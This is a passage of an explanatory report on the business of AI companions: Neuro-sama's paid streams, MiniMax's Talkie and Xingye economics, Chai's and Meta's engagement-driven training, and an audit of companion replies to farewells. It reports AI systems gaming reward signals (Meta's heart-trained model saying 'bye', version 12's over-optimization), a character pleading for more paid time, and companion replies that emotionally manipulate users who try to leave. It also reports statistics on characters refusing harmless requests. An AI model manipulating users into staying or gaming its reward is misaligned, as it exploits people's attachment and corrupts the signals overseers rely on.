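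A viewer who sends a gift gets a few seconds of attention in front of thousands of people. Unlike a private companion, Neuro-sama does not have a separate relationship with each viewer, and an hour spent on one fan's troubles would bore the rest. TechRadar's *Twitch’s most subscribed streamer is not human* argues that people who gift subscriptions are paying to take part in a spectacle and know that they are watching an AI.

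Knowing this does not prevent attachment. In the survey, 70% called Neuro-sama a virtual friend who provides companionship, and 69% an "electronic daughter" in need of care. At one birthday stream for Evil Neuro, many viewers felt the character had received less than its twin, and some became loyal fans out of protectiveness. An operator who noticed this could make money by staging neglect. Ye and colleagues do not accuse Vedal of that, but they recommend limits such as a cooling-off period for people who send many paid messages in a row.

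The survey probably overstates how attached the wider audience is. The researchers recruited partly through fan groups and offered plush toys as prizes. Just over half of the respondents watched almost daily.

### Vedal asks fans to stop

On 9 January 2026, with about a day left on the subathon clock, fans tried to break the record again during a stream by Evil Neuro. Vedal came on and asked them to "give it a rest". GameSpot reported that he told them they had given him and the twins "more than we need". Evil Neuro pleaded for a little more time on the clock and suggested it would be cruel to stop there. The train ended soon afterwards at level 72.

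Here the operator asked for less money while his character asked for more. The character's plea was entertaining and also worked as a sales pitch, whether Vedal had set it up or the model improvised it. Vedal's own request was easy to make after three weeks of record income, and he had designed the event so that gifts would prolong it. Viewers also kept giving. The channel had about 328,900 subscribers at the time of GameSpot's article and added some 14,000 more before the peak. Still, Vedal could decide on the spot that he had earned enough, which would be much harder for the managers of a listed company with a revenue forecast to meet.

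### Other AI streamers and the platforms' rules

Income figures for other AI entertainers are scarce. The closest comparison is with a human streamer, Pirate Software, who held the Hype Train record before Neuro-sama. His level 106 train in April 2024 brought in 54,380 subscriptions and more than 8.2 million Bits, according to Tubefilter's *An AI VTuber is setting world records on Twitch*. With a 50% share of subscriptions, then priced at $4.99, the train would have paid him about $218,000. Neuro-sama's level 111 train comes to about $266,000 at the same share and the newer price. Hype Trains could therefore raise sums of this size for a human streamer before Neuro-sama took the record.

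Other operators are trying constant availability instead. In September 2026 N3on, a human streamer on the rival site Kick, announced a never-ending stream featuring an AI version of himself that ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *N3on Launches 24/7 AI-Generated Stream of Himself* (Ocho, 2026) reported that viewers accused him of selling out and that he then said the stream was not AI. A never-ending stream has no countdown, which is what makes a subathon exciting, so it would need another way to get viewers to pay at the same moment.

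The platforms allow AI streamers to earn money, within limits. The 2023 ban shows that Twitch applies its conduct rules to an AI's speech and penalizes the owner's channel. *Twitch expands monetization access to all streamers* (Murko, 2026) reports that when Twitch widened access to Bits in May 2026, it also opened subscriptions to nearly all streamers. Advertising is harder to get because new creators must first build an audience and a record of following the rules, according to Amazon Ads, the advertising arm of Twitch's owner. Grayson (2026) reported in *Twitch Is Using AI To Decide Which Streamers Can Make Money* that Twitch now uses AI to help decide who qualifies. Kick added rules on AI-generated content in March 2026, according to the software vendor StreamChatAI.

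YouTube clarified in July 2025 that mass-produced or repetitive videos cannot earn money, regardless of how they are made. A live AI that responds to its audience would probably still qualify, but a channel of near-identical generated clips would not. In February 2027, YouTube is introducing a new watch-time threshold for ad income, but the lower thresholds for fan payments will stay the same. On both sites, a new AI streamer can therefore collect money from devoted fans well before it can earn anything from casual viewers.

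## Talkie and Xingye, companion apps paid for largely by advertising

Unlike a streamer such as Neuro-sama, a companion app has to pay for a separate conversation with each user, and most users pay nothing. Talkie and Xingye, two of the largest companion apps, get most of their revenue from advertising. Their owner, the Shanghai AI company MiniMax, had to publish detailed accounts before listing its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. The accounts list the apps' revenue by source but combine the apps' costs with those of other products.

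### What users get and what they pay for

MiniMax launched Talkie internationally in June 2023 and Xingye in China that September, according to the *History, Reorganization and Corporate Structure* chapter of its listing document. Users talk by text or voice to characters that remember earlier conversations, or play through semi-scripted stories. They can design a character by describing it or uploading a photo, and have made tens of millions of characters. Users average more than 70 minutes a day on the apps, according to the consultancy CIC, though this presumably counts only days when they open them.

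Free users of Talkie see banners, full-screen ads and short video ads, mostly for other apps and games. Advertising networks bid for each slot in real time, and MiniMax usually earns $2 to $10 per thousand views. Subscribers see no ads and get faster replies, better memory and more chances to have a reply rewritten. They pay in advance and cannot get a refund. Anyone can also buy credits to spend on items in the app.

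MiniMax has avoided large-scale advertising in its other consumer products because ads might put users off. The company says that it limits how often ads appear on Talkie and that they do not materially harm engagement or retention.

Most of the advertising money seems to come through very few companies. MiniMax's largest customer paid it $9.4 million in 2024, more than MiniMax's business platform earned from all its customers combined. That customer was therefore almost certainly an advertising network, and if so, it supplied nearly two thirds of that year's advertising revenue.

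### Revenue by source

The table combines the two apps, as MiniMax does. "Users" are mostly devices, so one person can count more than once.

| | 2023 | 2024 | January–September 2024 | January–September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising ($ million) | 0 | 14.6 | 9.9 | 11.2 |
| Subscriptions ($ million) | 0.6 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 6.6 |
| Top-ups ($ million) | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Total ($ million) | 0.8 | 19.5 | 13.5 | 18.8 |
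| Average monthly active users (million) | 2.9 | 14.7 | 12.4 | 20.1 |
| New users (million) | 10.4 | 85.6 | 55.1 | 51.0 |
| Paying users (million) | 0.12 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 1.39 |

Advertising went from nothing to 75% of the apps' revenue within a year. In the first nine months of 2025 its share was down to 60%, while subscriptions had reached 35%.

### Ten cents a month

The apps earn very little from each user. In the first nine months of 2025, they took in $18.75 million from an average of 20.05 million monthly users:

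$18.75 million ÷ (20.05 million users × 9 months) = 10.4 cents per user per month

The same calculation for each source of income gives the following, in cents per monthly user per month:

| | January–September 2024 | January–September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | 8.9 | 6.2 |
| Subscriptions | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| Top-ups | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Total | 12.1 | 10.4 |

The average user of the two apps brings in 6.2 cents of advertising revenue a month, which corresponds to between 6 and 31 ads at $2 to $10 per thousand views. MiniMax's description of its advertising suggests that Xingye carries few ads or none, in which case the average for Talkie alone must be higher. If half of the monthly users were on Talkie, each of them would bring in about 12 cents a month. For comparison, the VTuber agency COVER takes in about 8 cents of streaming revenue for every hour that someone watches.

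Paying users bring in far more revenue per person. Subscriptions and top-ups came to $7.56 million over the nine months, or $5.44 for each of the 1.39 million payers, down from $7.42 a year earlier. The company attributes the drop to the apps' spread among people who spend less. Anyone who bought something once counts as a payer, so many probably subscribed for only a month or two.

Fewer than 3% of users paid anything over nine months. The apps had at least 51 million users in that time, counting only new ones. The number of payers equals 7% of average monthly users, but that percentage overstates how common paying was because it compares nine months of payers with an average month's users.

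Most users also leave fairly soon. By the end of September 2025, the apps had gained 147 million users since launch, about seven times the number active in an average month. The averages in the table imply about 21.6 million monthly users in the last quarter of 2024, slightly more than in the following nine months. The 51 million people who joined in 2025 therefore did little more than replace those who had left.

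When the number of active users is roughly steady, dividing total months of use by the number of new users gives an estimate of how long the average user stays. The apps had 180 million user-months of activity (20.05 million users over nine months) and 51 million new users, or about 3.5 active months per new user. At 10.4 cents a month, a new user brings in about 37 cents before leaving, and MiniMax has to pay for that user's conversations out of this revenue.

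This may help explain why MiniMax cut its marketing. In the first nine months of 2024 it spent $52.1 million on promotion, or about 80 cents for each new user of its consumer products. Talkie and Xingye accounted for 84% of those users. A year later it had cut promotion spending by 31%, while new users of the two apps fell by only 7%. The company takes this as a sign of better retention and a stronger brand. But the user base stopped growing while 51 million people joined, which is hard to reconcile with better retention, though the earlier advertising had probably brought in some of the people who left.

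### What the conversations cost

Inference makes up nearly all of MiniMax's cost of sales, the direct cost of providing its products. According to *Financial Information*, another chapter of the listing document, its share was 97% in the first nine months of 2024 and 93% in the same period of 2025. As a percentage of revenue, inference costs fell from 94% to 71%. Most of the remaining cost of sales is commission to app stores and other distributors. Training new models is a much larger expense, which MiniMax counts separately as research.

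These percentages cover the whole company, including its video generator, Hailuo AI, and a platform that sells businesses access to its models. They do not show what it costs to provide an hour with a Talkie character. The closest figures are from the first nine months of 2024, when Talkie and Xingye earned all of MiniMax's consumer revenue. Consumer products brought in $13.5 million in that period and cost $16.7 million to provide, a gross margin of −23.5%.

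If the two apps accounted for the whole cost, each monthly user cost 15 cents a month and brought in 12 cents. But MiniMax also ran a general chatbot with 2.2 million monthly users and no revenue, and had just launched Hailuo AI. If those two products accounted for 19% of the cost, the companion apps broke even. If each chatbot user cost as much as a Talkie user, and Hailuo AI cost nothing, the companion apps made a loss of about 5% of revenue.

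The margin on consumer products improved to 4.7% in the first nine months of 2025, but by then Hailuo AI earned almost as much as the companion apps. If Talkie and Xingye had the same margin as the other consumer products, they cost about 10 cents per monthly user. If they still cost 15 cents, they lost more than $8 million, and Hailuo AI and the other products offset the loss. Both are possible, so the improvement doesn't show whether the companion apps had become profitable.

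Advertising alone probably did not cover the cost of the conversations in 2024. It brought in $9.9 million, which would have been enough only if at least 41% of the $16.7 million went to other products. Advertising may have come closer to covering the cost of free users than this suggests, since subscribers probably talk more than average and account for more of the cost. Another advantage of advertising is that app stores take no commission on it, though commissions came to only $0.6 million in those nine months, about 16% of what users of the two apps paid.

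### The value of an extra hour

In the profit-per-user model, another hour from a free user pays off directly only if the ads shown in that hour earn more than the inference costs. Each Talkie ad brings in between a fifth of a cent and one cent. Suppose the average monthly user spends seven hours a month on the apps (an invented figure) and costs 15 cents. An hour then costs about 2.1 cents, and the app would need to show between 3 and 11 ads to pay for it. An app that made its characters more gripping without showing more ads could lose money on the extra conversation.

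MiniMax can improve this balance by showing more ads, selling them at higher prices or using a cheaper model. But its advertising revenue per user fell by 30% between the first nine months of 2024 and the same period in 2025. Any of these could explain the fall: lower auction prices, growth in countries where ads are cheap, a larger share of users on Xingye, or a decision to show fewer ads. MiniMax has not published the breakdown needed to tell which.

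Subscription revenue more than doubled, while advertising revenue rose by 13% and the number of monthly users by 62%. Subscribers don't see ads, so an extra hour of use earns the company more only if it makes them more likely to renew or buy credits.

An extra hour from a free user is also valuable because it might lead to a subscription. The average payer spent $5.44 in nine months, while a typical free user who stayed that long would have brought in about 56 cents from ads. One new payer is therefore worth roughly ten free users, before subtracting the cost of running the conversations. If an extra hour raised the chance of subscribing by even half a percentage point, it would be worth about 2.7 cents, probably more than the ads shown in it.

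The subscription benefits fit this strategy. Better memory matters most to someone who already has a relationship with a character, and removing ads is worth more to someone who spends an hour a day in the app than to an occasional visitor. MiniMax therefore has a reason to let free users become attached and then charge for features that make the attachment more satisfying. Ads support this by covering part of the cost of free use and giving users a reason to subscribe.

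The shift toward subscriptions does not necessarily make the characters less compelling, since it mainly changes which users MiniMax most wants to keep. In the listing document, MiniMax credits the growth of its consumer products to a strategy "to drive user engagement and retention". This is a business goal, and does not show that the company trained its characters on either measure. The replies Talkie's characters give when a user says goodbye are more direct evidence of their behaviour than anything in the company's accounts.

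Conversations may also give MiniMax useful feedback. The company says that its growing number of consumer users helps it improve its products quickly. It does not estimate the monetary value of this, so an hour that loses money in the calculation above could still be worthwhile.

Some of MiniMax's safeguards limit use. The apps remind people during long sessions that they are talking to a virtual character, and a teen mode locks its users out between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. Xingye also has to comply with Chinese rules on companion chatbots. On the estimates above, if a free user spent an hour less on the apps, MiniMax would directly lose a few cents at most and might even save money. The greater commercial risk is that a user who breaks the habit never subscribes.

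### The move to business customers

The two apps generated 64% of MiniMax's revenue in 2024 and 35% in the first nine months of 2025. Their share has almost certainly fallen further since. MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* puts total 2025 revenue at $79.0 million, including $53.1 million from consumer products. Its discussion of revenue combines the companion apps with Hailuo AI and other consumer products, so the per-user calculation cannot be extended to the end of the year.

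MiniMax continued to invest in the characters, and late in 2025 it introduced M2-her, a language model made for Talkie and Xingye. MiniMax says the model is designed for more natural and personalized conversation, and that it ranked first in the world in a test of 100-turn dialogues. A character that stays coherent for that long is better company, but it also gives users one less reason to stop talking.

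By the middle of 2026 most of the revenue came from businesses and software developers. MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) gives this breakdown:

| | January–June 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer products | $21.2 million (70%) | $42.6 million (37%) |
| Business platform and services | $9.2 million (30%) | $73.9 million (63%) |
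| Total revenue | $30.4 million | $116.6 million |
| Gross margin | 12.1% | 17.9% |

Consumer revenue doubled, and Hailuo AI is the only product the company names as a reason. If Talkie and Xingye had kept earning at their 2025 rate of about $2.1 million a month, they would have made up 11% of total revenue in the first half of 2026.

The gross margin for these six months was higher than a year earlier but lower than the 25.4% for all of 2025. This is surprising because the business platform, which had a 69% margin in the first nine months of 2025, has since become the larger part of the company. At that margin, the platform alone would have made a gross profit of $51 million in the first half of 2026, but the whole company made $20.8 million. Either the platform became much less profitable or consumer products lost about $30 million. The first seems more likely because the platform grew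 so fast, but the combined figures are consistent with both.

MiniMax now depends much less on companion apps than a company that sells only those. It spent $297 million on research and development in those six months, more than twenty times what Talkie and Xingye would have earned at their 2025 rate. Even a large increase in chat time would hardly change its results, so its managers could make the characters less compelling without much financial harm. They also have less to lose by neglecting the apps, which had 20 million monthly users when MiniMax last reported a figure.

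## How Chai and Meta trained characters to keep people talking

Chai Research, which runs the companion app Chai, described its training method in detail in 2023, and Meta did the same for a much larger effort in March 2026. Both companies used a reward model, which scores possible replies, and ran randomized tests that judged success by how much people used the product. MiniMax has not published what it trains Talkie's characters to do.

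### Chai's three signals

Chai's users chat with characters that other users design, such as friends, mentors and figures from fiction. In 2023 the characters ran on GPT-J, an open language model that is small by current standards. Chai had trained it further on novels because ordinary dialogue data made its replies bland. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) argued that the critical goal for a social chatbot is to be engaging and entertaining.

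Companies often train reward models on rankings by paid annotators. The Chai team considered this slow and expensive, and expected annotators to struggle to judge which replies were engaging. It instead used three measures of its own users' behaviour. A reply counted as engaging if the user sent at least a chosen number of messages after it, and as satisfactory if the user did not regenerate it. The app also asked users to rate 5% of replies, and a rated reply counted as good if it got enough stars out of four.

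From millions of such labels, the team trained a small reward model, usually a version of GPT-2. The reward model reads the end of the conversation and a candidate reply, and estimates the probability that the reply would earn a good label:

R(reply) = P(good label | reply, conversation so far)

At each turn, GPT-J wrote four candidate replies, and the app showed the user the one with the highest R, a method called best-of-N selection. GPT-J itself did not change, so all the gains came from choosing among its replies.

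### Labelling a conversation by hand

The invented conversation below contains five replies from the character, labelled by Chai's rules with K = 2. A label of 1 marks a reply that the reward model should favour.

| The character's reply | What the user did next | Two more messages followed | Not regenerated | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about tomorrow's exam | Answered | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Changes the subject to the weather | Regenerated it, then answered the new version | 1 | 0 | 0 |
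| Jokes about the examiner | Answered | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Suggests an early night | Said thanks | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wishes the user luck | Closed the app | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The suggestion of an early night may well have been the most useful reply, but it gets a 0 in the third column because the conversation ended soon afterwards. Unlike the regeneration label, this label marks the last replies in every conversation as failures, whether the user left out of boredom or to get some sleep. A reward model trained on it will learn to give low scores to replies that tend to come before an ending, including good advice to stop.

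Chai's main measure of success was mean conversation length:

mean conversation length = user messages in all conversations ÷ number of conversations

The conversation above counts as 5, so together with one of 15 messages it would give a mean of 10. The average was unstable because a few conversations were extremely long. Of the 531,044 conversations on 25 October 2022, half had ten messages or fewer, but 1.2% had more than 500 and 0.1% had more than 5,000. Irvine and colleagues therefore excluded conversations of over 100 messages from the average. This made the statistics more reliable but removed the heaviest use from the main measure.

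### What Chai's tests found

The team randomly assigned users to the app with or without a reward model and compared conversation lengths, usually over twelve hours. With 12 million training examples, a reward model trained on the label for continued conversation lengthened conversations by 51%, and one trained on the regeneration label by 21%. But predicting star ratings lengthened them by at most 10%, perhaps because users gave the full four stars to 84% of the replies they rated.

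Every tenfold increase in the number of examples added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, with no sign of levelling off at 24 million. A tenfold increase in the size of the reward model added only 5 points. Because each conversation supplies more labels, an app with many users has an advantage that a competitor cannot easily buy.

Showing the best of 16 candidates instead of 4 lengthened conversations by a further 14%. Combined with the 51% gain, that would come to about the paper's top figure of "up to 70%". But generating more candidates takes more computing, and a one-second delay shortened conversations by 3%, so the team stayed with four.

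The team also followed separate groups of new users for thirty days, with a different reward-model target for each group. The changes below are relative to using no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Share of replies regenerated | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not regenerate the reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
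| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

Of the three targets, the one that lengthened conversations most improved retention least, so a company that optimized only for conversation length would have chosen the worst one for keeping customers. Avoiding replies that users rejected barely lengthened conversations but doubled the gain in retention. The retention figures have margins of about 4.5 points, so the last two rows are too close to rank.

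Chai had commercial reasons to want both retention and long conversations. Retention kept subscribers renewing, and long conversations brought free users up against their limit of 70 messages a day, which gave them a reason to pay.

Parts of the paper are a rough draft, with the letter X in place of some results. The retention test is still good evidence that the method worked, because Chai assigned the groups at random and followed them for a month. It is weaker evidence for the team's main assumption that people talk longer because they enjoy it. The team did not ask users in any of the tests whether they were glad to have spent the time.

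### Chai after 2023

Chai's later publications describe newer methods with the same aim. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), which tested a blend of several models, names user engagement as the "main objective function" and retention as the industry standard for judging a chatbot. The company's research page, *AI Post Training*, credits blending with a 30% improvement in retention. A press release that the television station WFMJ carried in 2025 lists several techniques for training on human preferences and says they improve retention on day 30. It also advertises that Chai's users spend 196% more time in the app than ChatGPT's users do, or nearly three times as much.

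Chai states its objective more openly than most companies do. Its *Applied Research* page says that only better AI raises "metrics such as monetization and engagement". *Conversation with CHAI AI* (2026), a company press release on PR Newswire, reports revenue of over $100 million a year and a team of about 15. The release calls Chai "the most engaging social AI", but in it the founder, William Beauchamp, also says that the safety system should protect users' long-term well-being. Chai has not published how it measures long-term well-being.

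### Meta's goal and training cycle

Meta lets people create AI characters and share them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trained 15 versions of the model behind these characters, starting from its own Llama 3.1. Seven came before the public launch in July 2024 and eight after, the last in March 2025. The paper defines the goal as "improving user engagement breadth and depth".

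Nobody can train a model directly on the number of days people come back. Training works by calculating how a tiny change in the model would change its score, and there is no way to calculate that for this goal. Meta trained reward models as a substitute, used them to improve the characters, and then checked with real users whether engagement had gone up.

Each cycle began with conversations from the version then in use. Meta filtered them for safety and privacy, removed near-duplicates and capped each character's share of the sample at 3%. Trained annotators then chose the more engaging reply from each pair. They also flagged needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrote poor replies. Meta used these judgements to update its reward models.

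Meta then trained the characters' model in three stages. In the first, called rejection sampling, the model learned to imitate the highest-scoring replies from a pool of candidates. Chai had made a similar selection while the user waited, but Meta used it to produce training examples. The second stage, a short round of training on preferred and rejected replies, fixed urgent safety and style problems. The third was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. Meta applied this to one reply at a time, so it never directly rewarded the model for steering a whole conversation.

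The best candidate went into a seven-day A/B test, typically with 10% of traffic on the new model and 10% on the old. Conversations from the test were used in the next cycle. Reinforcement learning on conversations with the latest model gave 10.6% more engagement depth than the same training on conversations with older models.

### Annotators before users

Meta's main reward model learned from the annotators' choices. It gives each reply a score r and converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

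P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If reply A scores 2 and reply B scores 1, the model predicts that an annotator would choose A 73% of the time. The last reward model in the paper's comparison matched annotators' choices on 75% of pairs from recorded conversations and 65% of pairs from live ones. Guessing would give 50%. The training therefore relied on a reward model that was rather inaccurate on live conversations, which is one reason Meta needed the tests on real users.

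Meta also trained models to predict whether a user would continue within ten minutes of a reply, react to it with a heart or a thumb up or down, or write feedback. It regularly used only the predictions of continuing and of a thumbs-up, as additional scores for selecting examples to imitate. User behaviour was a secondary signal for Meta, whereas Chai had relied on it completely.

### Breadth and depth

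The two measures of engagement cover the week of the A/B test:

breadth = average, over all users in the group, of (days active ÷ days in the test)

depth = total use ÷ number of users who were active at all

Nie and colleagues don't specify the unit of use in the second formula, but they mention total messages sent as an example. Suppose a group has four users. Ana is active on all seven days and sends 140 messages, Ben is active on two days and sends 20, and the other two never open a chat. Breadth is (1 + 2/7 + 0 + 0) ÷ 4, or 32%, and depth is 160 ÷ 2, or 80 messages.

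The measures can move in opposite directions. If a new version leads a third person to send a single message, breadth rises to 36% and depth falls to 54. If it instead causes Ben to leave, breadth falls to 25% and depth rises to 140, even though people are using the product less. An increase in depth is convincing only if breadth does not fall.

### Fifteen versions

Before the launch, Meta relied mostly on annotators, who preferred version 7 to OpenAI's GPT-4o in 46% of comparisons, up from 37% for version 3. Small tests of versions 2 to 4 on real users suggested modest gains. The table shows the eight versions after the launch. Its last two columns show how often the reward model preferred the new version's reply to the old version's, on conversations from users and on conversations from staff and contractors.

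| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (August 2024) | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 (September) | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 (September) | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 (October) | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 (November) | +0.1% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 (January 2025) | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
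| 14 (February) | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 (March) | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

If engagement was counted in messages, an active user who would have sent 100 in a week sent about 119 with version 13. Nie and colleagues count seven of the eight versions as improvements. Six scored higher on both measures, and for four of those (10, 11, 13 and 14) both increases were statistically significant.

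If each change had a lasting effect that added to the one before, together they would increase breadth by about 21% and depth by about 74%. The tests cannot confirm this, because each test ran for only a week and people may use a new version more eagerly at first. According to the paper, the growth in engagement over this period was also not entirely due to the models.

Some of the gains came from new features. Letting characters make pictures on request raised breadth by 1.7%. Breadth rose by a further 2.1% with version 10, which let characters send pictures without being asked. Other gains came from fixing errors. For example, characters had often answered Hindi speakers in English, and Meta cut these errors from 75% to 1.5% on a difficult test set.

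### Why version 12 failed

Version 12 was the best yet by the reward model's scores on user traffic, where it beat its predecessor 70.7% of the time. But real users sent no more messages than before, or slightly fewer. On internal traffic, the same kind of scoring gave it a win rate of only 43.7%, which put it behind its predecessor.

This is a typical case of over-optimization. A reward model is reliable only for replies similar to those it learned from. Reinforcement learning keeps pushing the chatbot toward higher-scoring replies, and past some point the easiest ones to find are those the reward model mistakenly scores too high. Scores then keep rising while the replies stop improving or get worse.

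Nie and colleagues responded with a rule that win rates should stay below 65%, and ideally around 60%. They report that versions 13 to 15 followed this rule and that engagement recovered. But version 14, which achieved the largest gain in breadth, had a win rate of 68.1% on user traffic. Version 11 also exceeded the limit. The gap between win rates on user and internal traffic looks like a better warning sign, since only version 12 won on user traffic while clearly losing on internal traffic. Both rules are based on a single failure, so there isn't much evidence for either.

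Without an A/B test with users, Meta would have had good reason to consider version 12 its greatest success.

### Why Meta did not train directly on user signals

After version 12, the team kept its predictions of user behaviour out of reinforcement learning altogether. It had found several biases in them that a model could exploit:

- Users tend to skip the thumbs-up on a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so a model trained on thumbs-up would favour long answers over asking what the user meant.
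- They often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when people are exchanging thanks and compliments. Rewarding this encourages flattery, a problem OpenAI had already met in ChatGPT.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions varies by activity. A reward model can score well by recognizing romantic role-play, say, without judging the reply.
- A user's reaction may reflect the mood of the previous few messages more than the latest reply.

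A separate experiment showed that correcting the reward model is not always enough. The team removed all emoji from replies before scoring them, so emoji could not affect the reward. After 120 training steps, the average number of emoji per reply had still risen from 0.2 to 0.48, because the model copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

All these objections are about whether the signals reliably predict engagement. The paper calls for more research on how to use such signals in reinforcement learning, and it does not argue that a user's decision to keep talking is the wrong thing to reward. If someone solved the technical problems, the paper would give Meta no reason to avoid training on these signals.

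### Hearts and goodbyes

An earlier Meta experiment, described in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), trained a model directly on a user signal, the heart, or "Love", that users of the Meta AI assistant can attach to a reply. About one message in a thousand gets one. The researchers chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week, though this is only a correlation.

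They trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with two others, for helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and safety (0.3). They then compared three versions of the assistant, each with a different weight on hearts, using at least a million prompts per version.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts received | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
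| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The assistant became more cheerful, but it also started saying goodbye for no reason. In one example, a user greeted it, and it replied that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. Other users got a farewell after every message. Han and colleagues traced this to the training data. People often give a heart as they leave, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The model had learned to say goodbye without the good conversation that normally comes first.

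The researchers found that only the version with the highest weight visibly exploited the reward. But the milder version said "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline, and both versions asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The 28% increase in hearts also amounted to only 28 more per 100,000 messages.

The model trained on hearts learned to say goodbye too soon, whereas Chai's label for continued conversation should teach a model to avoid goodbyes, because it penalizes a reply after which the user leaves. Neither company set out to teach its model about endings. Each habit follows from when the training signal appears, so one can predict some of a character's behaviour from the signal its maker uses. Direct tests would be needed to show how Chai's characters actually respond to a goodbye.

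### What the companies measured about welfare and safety

None of these experiments measured whether users were better off. Chai recorded conversation length, regenerated replies, star ratings and retention. Meta's paper on characters gives well-being as one purpose of the product, but reports only engagement, tone, refusals, formatting, general ability and how well the model followed a character's description. It contains no results on loneliness, sleep, regret or time with other people. Neither company reports separately on its heaviest users, although on the one day for which Chai published figures, over 6,000 conversations had more than 500 messages.

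Both companies describe checks for harmful content. Meta runs automatic safety classifiers when someone creates a character, during chats and whenever it selects training data. It rejects a new character that fails any required rule, sends unclear cases to human reviewers, and releases a model only after red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Characters refused 49% of harmless user requests in version 9 and 20% in version 15, according to the paper's appendix (the main text gives lower figures). The paper does not report how often harmful replies got through, so readers cannot tell whether the characters also became more willing to do things they should refuse.

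Chai's early safety checks were simpler. *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework* (Lu, Korshuk and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company fed logged conversations to each new character and discarded the character if a classifier flagged its replies. The company measured safety across the platform by the share of words that appeared on a list covering sex, violence, hate and self-harm. By that measure, a character that kindly discusses a user's suicidal thoughts scores worse than one that encourages them using words that aren't on the list.

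Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, later asked Chai about its practices from July to September 2025. According to *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, Chai did not direct users to help when it detected self-harm in their messages, and it did not check the output of all its models. It had the equivalent of 6.5 people working on trust and safety, including some engineers who spent up to 40% of their time on it. Chai red-teamed models before release and tracked how often conversations touched on prohibited topics. It has since begun redirecting some harmful prompts as they arrive, and it ended free access in Australia in March 2026.

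### Are engaging replies better replies?

Both companies argue that people talk longer to a character, and return to it, because its replies are good. Some of their evidence supports this. Chai's largest gain in retention came from avoiding replies that users had rejected. Meta's characters departed from their descriptions in 27% of replies in version 2 and 6% in version 8. Few users would prefer a character that does this or answers in the wrong language. When replies are poor, fixing them probably raises both engagement and enjoyment.

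Safety can also help the business. Lu, Korshuk and colleagues (2023) found in *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight* that some moderation increased retention on Chai, while heavy-handed moderation seemed to do harm. But a company that follows this finding will moderate only to the point where retention is highest, and will leave out any protection that would drive users away, even if it prevents serious harm.

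The argument gets weaker as the obvious faults disappear. Training Meta's assistant to earn hearts made it less helpful by the company's own scoring. Version 7 of the characters solved 50.5% of the problems on MATH, a mathematics test, while the Llama model it was built from solved 68%, though this matters little to someone who wants company. The annotators who judged Meta's replies were asked to pick the more engaging one, so their approval is not independent evidence that engaging replies are good for people.

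The 19.4% increase in depth could come from replies that people valued more, replies that made it harder to stop, or both. As in the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, the amount of use is not enough to tell which. The question matters most for companionship, which Zhang, Zhao and colleagues linked to lower well-being. Training for hearts also had the strongest effect on role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

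Chai and Meta could easily have tested whether the extra conversation did users any good, because they had already done the difficult part of such an experiment by randomly assigning users to more and less engaging models. A few weeks later, the companies could have asked both groups how they were sleeping, how lonely they felt and whether they wished they had used the app less.

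## What companion apps do when users try to leave

A user who says goodbye has made clear that they want to stop, whereas a long conversation alone may just be a good one. If the character's next reply keeps them talking, the company gets more use from someone who had decided to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, recorded such replies on six apps and tested their effect on people in three experiments.

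### How often people say goodbye

Many people close the app without saying goodbye. To measure how many do say it, De Freitas and colleagues searched three sets of conversations for 60 common farewells, such as "gtg" and "ttyl". At least one appeared in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a well-being companion. The third set came from an earlier experiment on loneliness, where at least one appeared in 11.8% of 2,198 conversations.

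Longer conversations were more likely to contain a farewell, and more than half of very long ones did. Part of this increase may be because the search covered whole conversations, which gave longer ones more chances to produce a match. Even so, a company that wanted to act on goodbyes could do so in only a minority of conversations, mostly those in which people were already absorbed.

### The audit of 1,200 farewells

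The audit covered PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user, so the farewells were simulated, although the abstract calls them "real". After four exchanges with a character, the researchers sent a stock goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now" and saved the reply. They did this 200 times per app, each time with a new account or conversation. Two people judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative, and they almost always agreed.

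| App | Manipulative replies, out of 200 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 | 59% |
| Talkie | 114 | 57% |
| Replika | 62 | 31% |
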